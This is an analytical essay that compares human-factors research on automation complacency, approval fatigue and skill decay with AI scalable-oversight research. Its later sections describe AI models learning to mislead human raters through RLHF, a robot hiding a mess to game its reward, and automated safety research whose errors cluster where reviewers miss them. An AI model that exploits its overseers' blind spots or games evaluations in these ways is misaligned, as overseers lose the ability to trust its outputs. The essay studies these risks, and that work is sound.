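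The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but most of the contributing factors it listed concerned her employer, Uber. The company had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate means of countering their complacency. The Board attributed all three failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Its managers also neglected their monitoring, much as she had. They could review recordings of what the operators did at the wheel, but, in the Board's words, "they rarely did so".

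Raji and Dobbe emphasize the missing safeguards more than the drivers' lapses, whereas the Board named both. In both cars, a person had the technical means to stop the system in time and didn't use it. Two crashes can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the trips on which an inattentive driver gets home safely.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Since 2025, many programmers have taken on the job of monitoring AI coding agents. These are language models that write software and act on the programmer's computer, for example by running commands, reading files or installing other software. Many agents stop to ask permission before such actions. A busy programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, usually while doing something else.

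Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier figure of 93 percent. Neither figure is proof of carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes for larger pieces of work, so they are capable of refusing, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

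To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

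The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Having a tester review everything the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had decided to make the default, and the testers' own files were not at risk. Both facts are reasons to expect the testers to score lower than a programmer would at work. They don't easily explain why the score was this low, or why it was even lower later in the session, although people in long sessions may have differed in other ways from those in short ones.

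*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the common term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Of the 107 programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

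Developers who review code carefully don't seem much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful reading of the code can miss a command that deletes a file or exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code.

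New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note from Anthropic's usage records that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users may still be supervising the agent, but by watching its overall work and stepping in rather than approving each step.

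Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve bad actions when they have seen only a few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, and so saw only about 11 requests. The group with rules blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the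 gap, but people did not decide more carefully when they had fewer requests to review.

The longest record comes from code review, in which a person examines a proposed change before it goes into a shared program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Even the higher approval rate is far below 97 percent. These reviewers were judging finished work, often hours after it arrived, and nothing was waiting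 for them to click.

Reviewing AI output can be unsatisfying work even when there is no rush. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight university tutors whose duties included reading an AI assistant's conversations with students and commenting on its answers. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week, but they disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Mackworth's men kept up their performance when someone told them how they were doing, but the tutors had no such feedback.

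### Is complacency a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers were too quick to blame the operator. Attention is limited, so checking one thing leaves less time to check others. An operator who rightly checks a very reliable machine only rarely will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. A missed failure is therefore not enough to prove complacency. Researchers must first establish how often the operator should have checked, given the failure rate and the stakes, and then show that the operator checked less often than that.

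The calculation is easy to write down. If a share p of actions are harmful, a check detects a share d of them, each costs H, and the check itself costs c, then checking pays when

p × d × H > c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one command in 10,000 is harmful and that a ten-second check detects half of the harmful ones. Checking is then worthwhile only if a harmful command is as bad as losing more than 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, of work. A programmer with a good backup might reasonably approve every command without checking, but one working on a hospital's live records should check each one.

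This is a good objection to much of the evidence above. The volunteers with the steady automation in 1993 could have detected more failures, since others with the same workload did, but we can't infer from that how many they should have detected. The objection also weakens the case for habituation in code review. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in comments to habit because, they argue, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting as closely as before. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less, and better code would attract fewer comments anyway. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

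Parasuraman and Manzey replied that researchers can measure checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify it, then recorded which ones the students opened. The students tended to leave some of the necessary readings unopened. In later studies of this kind, some people opened every reading they needed, saw figures that contradicted the aid's diagnosis, and accepted it anyway. Because they had taken the time to check, a wish to save time cannot explain their mistake.

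The surveys of programmers also give little sign that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and people who work on dangerous systems may have other protections, but if higher stakes led to more careful checking, one would expect the opposite results.

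An overseer may judge correctly what he stands to gain or lose by looking away, yet ignore the risk to others. The Uber operator glanced at her phone to watch a television programme, but most of the risk fell on people in the road.

It is also hard to estimate p. A long run of harmless requests is weak evidence about the rate of rare events, although it feels strong. After n trials without a failure, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A programmer who has approved 1,000 commands without trouble can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. That is thirty times the rate in the example above, and at 3 in 1,000 the ten-second check would save time on average if a harmful command wasted more than about two hours of work.

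## Can people still take over after automation has done the work?

An operator who notices a failure in time still has to deal with it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) write that losing situation awareness and manual skills can make this difficult. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. A highly skilled operator can lose it during one quiet shift, and a good display may restore it within a minute. But a display cannot give an operator manual skills, which fade over months or years, or never develop if a machine has always done the work.

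### Losing track of the system

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when one of its right-hand engines lost power. The autopilot worked against the uneven thrust while the crew attended to the engine and the falling airspeed. The captain knew how to fly a 747, but he did not know what state the aircraft was in when he disconnected the autopilot. Soon afterwards it rolled over and dived, and he regained control at about 9,500 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed his failure to monitor the flight instruments while preoccupied with the engine, and listed overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

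When someone who has only been watching an automated process is slow or poor at taking over, human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that such a person tends to respond to a malfunction later than someone who is controlling the process, and may then not know which action will stabilise the process.

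In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails, using a car navigation task in which volunteers chose routes. Some worked by hand, while others used an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules, which provided anything from advice to complete automation. When the system failed, people who had left everything to it took longer over their next decision than people who had been working by hand. They knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the trip. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, since people who still made part of the decision themselves kept more of their understanding. If so, using a camera to check whether a driver's eyes are on the road will detect only part of the problem.

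In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber went on to ask which parts of a task a machine can safely take over. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre. The task involved watching the screen, thinking up strategies, choosing one and carrying it out. Ten levels of automation divided these functions differently between student and computer. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plan. This help improved performance only while the automation was working, and students who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse when it failed.

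### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the prediction that the more a machine does, the better people should perform while it works and the worse they should perform when it fails. Researchers nicknamed this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of a given step or takes over later steps as well. A hospital computer that only flags an abnormal symptom has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the computer also diagnoses the patient, and higher still if it recommends a treatment and starts the infusion pump.

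Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that tested this in 2014. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so her team put the conditions within each experiment in order of automation and in order of performance, and compared the two orders. The measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

tau = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that come in the same order on both lists and D the number that come in opposite orders. A tau of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it worsened every time.

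The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation rose, with an average tau of −0.29, though results varied. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a decrease, four found no effect and two found an increase.

The harm after a failure was greatest where automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what they should do about it. In experiments that included this shift, the tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. That number comes from very few experiments, since only six included the shift and only nine of the original 18 measured performance after a failure at all. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand a situation better if they have to decide something about it. But a tau gives only the direction of an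 effect, so an airline cannot use the meta-analysis to predict whether its pilots will be one second slower or one minute slower. Most of the volunteers were also students.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning explained why they had lost faith in such predictions, listing control-room simulator studies going back to 1997. They argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, not just in degree, so results from simple tasks may not carry over to complex ones. They then tested the lumberjack effect directly with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation,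 and had to cope when a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse. Their workload did not fall as predicted, and their situation awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The procedure system was still working when the valve failed, and a system that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The situation awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various readings were, which an experienced operator may know without knowing the current readings. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those ratings too quickly.

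Their last objection was that only eight crews took part in each condition. In a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews, an effect must be a little over one standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. A smaller effect could still matter in a nuclear plant. The small sample could therefore explain why the study found no harm, but it does not readily explain why situation awareness went up.

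The objection about the valve is a fair point about the lumberjack effect, but it matters less to someone who runs a plant, because operators have to deal with stuck valves as well as faulty computers. Bainbridge worried about both. This study gives some reassurance about stuck valves, but none about cases in which the computer itself recommends the wrong step.

Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex task, railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Again, though, the disruptions were to the trains and the automation kept helping throughout, so the study did not test what happens when automation fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work is still an open question. The laboratory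 evidence for it is fairly good, but there is no large enough study in which professionals lose the automation they rely on.

### What pilots forget

Even a pilot who understands the situation perfectly may be out of practice. Bainbridge thought both physical and mental skills would deteriorate, but had little evidence. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the two kinds of skill separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation, and graded their performance.

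The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised it. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

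This suggests that pilots who follow the flight attentively may retain the thinking skills without doing the work by hand. But it is only a correlation, and less able pilots may let their minds wander more. The study also had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had flown years earlier, so it can't show how much anyone had lost. The results do suggest that if an airline tests only whether its pilots can hold a heading by hand, it will test the skill they are least likely to have lost.

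In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found less reassuring evidence about manual flying skills. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach to a runway by hand, using basic instruments, and measured how far each aircraft strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience or the time since initial training.

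The two results are compatible if a pilot can become measurably less precise and still fly acceptably. Long-haul pilots also get less practice because someone who flies for eleven hours at a stretch makes few landings in a month, with or without automation. *Flying the Needles* is therefore good evidence that precise handling deteriorates without practice, but weaker evidence about how much of the deterioration automation causes.

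### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official investigation, by the French agency BEA, supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from the accident, which is that automation has made pilots forget how to fly.

According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall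 warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never made the nose-down inputs needed to recover. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed readings had been wrong for less than one minute.

Some of the factors the BEA listed are closely tied to automation. When the autopilot disconnected, the crew were badly startled and did not understand what was happening. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, but no display showed this clearly. The flight director, which shows a pilot which way to steer, may have led the crew to think that their inputs were right. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose.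 He might then have taken the warning as a response to lowering the nose, which was the correct action.

The report also says that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where airliners normally fly on autopilot, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This suggests that they had never acquired the skill. The investigators had no earlier test to show whether these pilots had once been better at it. A few minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, so they had not dozed off while monitoring the flight.

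The BEA examined thirteen other events in which Airbus A330 and A340 crews lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Several of those crews also failed to apply the proper procedure, so the problem was not limited to the two copilots, but a failed takeover was far from inevitable.

### Doctors who use AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, and randomised trials have generally found that they raise this rate while they are switched on.

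In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it and the three months after. The centres introduced AI as part of a trial, and doctors then performed some examinations with it and some without. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent (226 of 795) before its introduction and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

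But nobody had randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Other critics doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and noted that the patients in the two periods may have differed in how many adenomas they had.

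The examinations with AI in the later period give these critics some support. Doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3 percent), also below the earlier rate without AI. If AI normally raises detection, something else may have lowered it at these centres. Alternatively, the doctors may have got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, but that seems a lot to attribute to three months' use.

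Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each suspicious growth may search less actively when the AI is off. That would be closer to automation bias, where people take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, and it might disappear after a week without the aid, while a lost skill would take longer to return. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to take the AI away for some time and keep measuring the doctors' performance.

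### Programmers who use AI

There are better-controlled experiments with programmers, but they study people learning something new rather than experts losing what they know. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the other group scored 67 percent. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

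The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Among the programmers with AI, those who had it write everything generally did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. The programmers chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect how keen they were to learn.

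In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2025) found a similar division among students in coding classes. Students who had a language model produce solutions covered more topics but understood them less well, whereas those who asked it for explanations understood more. Access to the model also led students to overestimate how much they had learned, so learners may not notice that they need more practice.

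These studies were short, and a quiz taken right after an hour's work doesn't measure what a programmer will know after five years on the job. They do support Bainbridge's claim that people develop usable knowledge by using it and seeing the result. They also concern a skill that overseers of AI coding agents need, because repairing an agent's code requires debugging it. Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", and warn that people who start by delegating a task to an agent may never become expert enough to supervise it. That is a reasonable inference from the learning experiments, but no experiment described here has followed experienced programmers for years to see whether supervising agents makes them worse at it.

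### Is lost skill a price worth paying?

Flying became much safer while pilots were handing over more of their work to computers. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that air travel killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a fall in risk by a factor of about 39. Better engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and accident investigation all contributed, so automation doesn't explain the whole improvement. But this record would be hard to explain if deskilling had been very dangerous overall.

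Pilots may still handle failures worse than they once did, if failures have become rare enough to compensate. This was the case at the hypothetical plant, where out-of-practice operators had fewer accidents. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which more reliable automation leaves people less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. In aviation, these effects have evidently not outweighed the benefits of automation.

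This argument is a good defence of automation, but not of letting skills decline. The safety record shows how modern flying compares with flying fifty years ago. The relevant comparison is between modern aircraft flown by well-practised pilots and the same aircraft flown by rusty ones. It may be possible to keep most of the benefits of automation and still have pilots who cope well when it fails. Letting a skill decline is justified only if the burden of maintaining it would outweigh the benefit, and that will vary by skill. If its map displays have good backups, an airline could reasonably care less about whether its pilots can navigate without a display than about whether they can fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet.

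Programmers have already given up some skills without much regret. Most cannot check the machine code a compiler makes from their programs, but they rarely need to, because compilers seldom get it wrong. Debugging could one day become another skill they can do without, but not while employers still rely on people to find the mistakes an AI agent has missed.

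## How closely do the ironies match the scalable oversight problem?

A person may approve a bad answer because they were tired or rushed, because they could not have seen the mistake however long they looked, or because the system had learned which mistakes they overlook. These causes look the same from outside, but a rest break helps only with tiredness. Anyone comparing research on automation with research on AI oversight therefore has to check whether the two fields describe the same causes, as well as the same failures.

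The table lists a grade for each main claim. "Same mechanism" means that the same cause produces the failure in both settings, so we should be able to learn something about AI labs from evidence gathered in control rooms. "Similar symptom" means that the failures look alike but have different causes.

| Problem | In Bainbridge and later human factors research | In scalable oversight research | Grade |
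|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is less able than the system | Operators check a computer that decides better than they do | People supervise models that outperform them | Same mechanism |
| The system is too fast to check | Operators can't verify the computer's decisions in real time | An agent acts too often or too fast for people to judge | Same mechanism, but only at run time |
| People get the tasks that nobody could specify | Designers leave operators whatever they can't automate | Developers use human judges where no program can check the answer | Same mechanism |
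| The overseer doesn't look closely | Failures are rare and other work competes for attention | A thorough evaluation costs too much to repeat thousands of times | Similar symptom |
| Everything looks normal when it isn't | A controller compensates for a fault until it no longer can | A system learns to pass the check without doing the task | Similar symptom |
| The overseer loses skill | A central concern since 1983 | Absent from the early papers | No counterpart until recently |
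| The overseer's verdicts change the system | Absent from Bainbridge's paper | The basis of training on human judgments | No counterpart |
| The system learns what the overseer misses | Absent from Bainbridge's paper | A central concern | No counterpart |

### Where the mechanism is the same

Bainbridge's operators have to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If the computer is a language model, this is very nearly Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of scalable oversight. The main objection to her argument is that people can often recognise a bad result. This objection also applies to language models, but it is probably weaker there because their mistakes more often look fine. When a chemical plant is run badly, the pressure or the product will usually show it, but a reader may never notice that a summary of the medical literature is wrong.

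The match with the 2016 definition is looser. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a user with a few hours to spare would judge correctly. Bainbridge seems to have thought much the same about most tasks. She ends her paper by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, and that the difficulty is that they are much less effective under it. Her argument about competence takes up only a few sentences of a paper that is mostly about people who lack time, practice or information.

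The two papers agree about speed, even in some details. Amodei and colleagues discuss it under "safe exploration", the problem of letting a system experiment as it learns without letting it do damage. They write that if a person has to approve risky actions, the system needs something safe to do while it waits. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in processes that nobody can simply switch off, such as flight, where someone or something has to keep the process stable while the operator works out what is wrong. A rater who compares two finished answers doesn't have this problem, because nothing happens while the rater thinks.

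The match is less obvious for the leftover tasks. AI developers automate judgment much as Bainbridge's designers automated control. They use programs to check answers where they can, as in much of mathematics and coding, and leave human judges the tasks for which nobody can write down what a good answer is, many of which people judge badly.

### Where only the symptom is similar

Both fields describe overseers who don't look closely enough, but for nearly opposite reasons. An operator on a quiet night shift has hours to watch the dials but sees almost nothing happen, while the designer of the cleaning robot doesn't have time to evaluate its thousands of trials. More frequent signals might help the operator but would make the designer's problem worse. Programmers who approve an agent's actions have some of both problems, because they get many requests and nearly all are harmless.

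A controller that "camouflages" a fault, as Bainbridge put it, closely resembles Amodei and colleagues' robot that hides a mess under the rug, but they hide problems for different reasons. The controller would hide the fault even if nobody were watching, because its job is to correct deviations. The robot hides the mess only because it is rewarded for a floor without visible dirt.

This affects what an engineer can do about it. A display that shows how hard the controller is working will reveal the fault and keep revealing others like it. But if the engineer improves the check on the robot, the robot may just learn to pass the new one.

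### Skill decay

Human factors researchers have worried for decades about what happens to overseers over time. Amodei and colleagues don't raise this when they define scalable oversight or when they consider having a person approve risky actions. Gan and Gan say in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that Bowman and colleagues also take people's ability as given in their experiments.

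The omission was reasonable at the time. The user of a cleaning robot will not forget what a clean office looks like, and someone hired for a few months to compare chatbot answers has little skill to lose. Skill decay matters when the overseers are programmers or scientists who learned to judge the work by doing it, and AI now does it for them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which cites Bainbridge, warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but not accurately judge the outcome. It adds that junior staff may never get the experience they need to do so.

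Scalable oversight could make this worse, because many proposals give the overseer an AI assistant. Bainbridge had a similar concern about computer displays. She cited research suggesting that people remember data better the more they have to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think.

Gan and Gan, one an economist and the other at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model a version of this suspicion mathematically. An organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice, knowing that its automated checker will sometimes be unavailable. Skilled reviewers add less while a better checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to maintain their skill. In their worked example, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works, and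 one with a strong checker detects 99.3 percent. But the second organisation has given up routine practice, so when the checker first fails after a long working spell, its reviewers detect 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent at the first organisation.

These figures come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose, and they point out that some tools make expertise more valuable instead of less. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so complacency is not the cause. On average they benefit. Over a long period, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the other organisation. A plant with rare failures and operators who are out of practice faces the same trade-off. The trade-off becomes a bad one if errors tend to occur just when the checker is down, for instance because one software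 change both breaks the checker and introduces the errors.

### When the overseer's verdicts train the system

An overseer may miss a model's errors. When developers train the model on people's verdicts, those verdicts also influence which errors it makes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater approves 95 percent of right answers. Training could lead a model to either of two policies, a policy being a learned way of behaving. Policy A is right 70 percent of the time, and the rater approves 20 percent of its wrong answers. Policy B is right only 50 percent of the time, but its mistakes are harder to see, and the rater approves 60 percent of them. If q is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the rater approves, and f the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, then

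overall approval = q × a + (1 − q) × f.

For the two policies this gives

A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725

B: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775.

Training on approval favours B, the less accurate policy. In 1,000 answers, the rater would approve 60 wrong ones from A and 300 from B.

The formula also shows when this is likely to happen. Starting from policy A, one more percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.75 points, while one more point in the share of wrong answers that get past the rater raises it by only 0.30. Improving accuracy therefore raises approval more, if the model can achieve it. Starting from policy B, the figures are 0.35 and 0.50, so becoming more convincing raises approval more. If a task is too hard for a model to get right, the model may therefore drift towards B, and the further it drifts, the weaker the incentive to become more accurate.

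Nothing like this happens to Bainbridge's operators. They may overlook a certain kind of pump failure for twenty years without making the pump any more likely to fail that way. If engineers repair every fault the operators report, the remaining faults will mostly be ones the operators don't notice. But those repairs only remove visible faults, while training on approval can also add invisible ones. Policy B makes 200 more mistakes than policy A in every 1,000 answers.

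Suppose the rater in the example gets tired, approves half of all answers without reading them, and judges the rest as before. Approval rises to 86.25 percent for A and 88.75 percent for B. B's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, but B stays ahead. If instead the rater missed every kind of mistake equally often, neither policy could gain by making one kind rather than another, and the more accurate policy would get more approval. Most research on vigilance measures how often people miss things, but for training it matters more which things they miss.

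Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering settings, evaluators accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent.

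That would be close to policy B, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment when they examined and reran its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The software had cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to be right, so it can raise its score only by being convincing. In the one setting that they reran with complete passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

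Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations in their rerun. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return when they kept the newer model and cut the passages short again, so its cause is unclear. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

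### Recent work that joins the two problems

Mitchell and colleagues connect the two lines of thought in their paper on AI agents. They claim that oversight degrades the overseer, and add that developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by whether users approve. A tired overseer may accept any fluent explanation of a plan that an alert one might question. If developers count those approvals as successes, the next version of the agent will tend to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

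This is how inattention can distort the training signal as well as weaken it. Approving answers unread doesn't change which of two policies ranks higher. But an overseer who saves effort by judging answers on their fluency has a consistent blind spot, which a model can learn to exploit. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a potential one. There is evidence for several of its parts, such as approval fatigue and people's preference for flattering answers, but nobody has followed an agent and its users through the whole loop. The loop also requires developers to train on approvals without checking them against an independent measure of the oversight's quality.

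Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply similar reasoning to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They discuss a plan that many in the field take seriously, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. People would read the results and decide whether the next model is safe enough to use. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent attempts sabotage. Training rewards the agents for work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

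They give other reasons why such errors would be hard to find, some of which Bainbridge would have recognised. Agents produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be beyond any human reader. Others would have been new to her. Agents make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test a file name from which the model can tell that it is being tested for scheming.

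Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a one in twenty chance of being false, and would all miss the danger if it were. Then the chance is at least one in twenty.

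In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because testing a wrong verdict would mean releasing a dangerous model. For the same reason, people who judge whether advanced models are safe may never find out which of their judgments were right. Without the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential, they have little chance to become good at judging safety.

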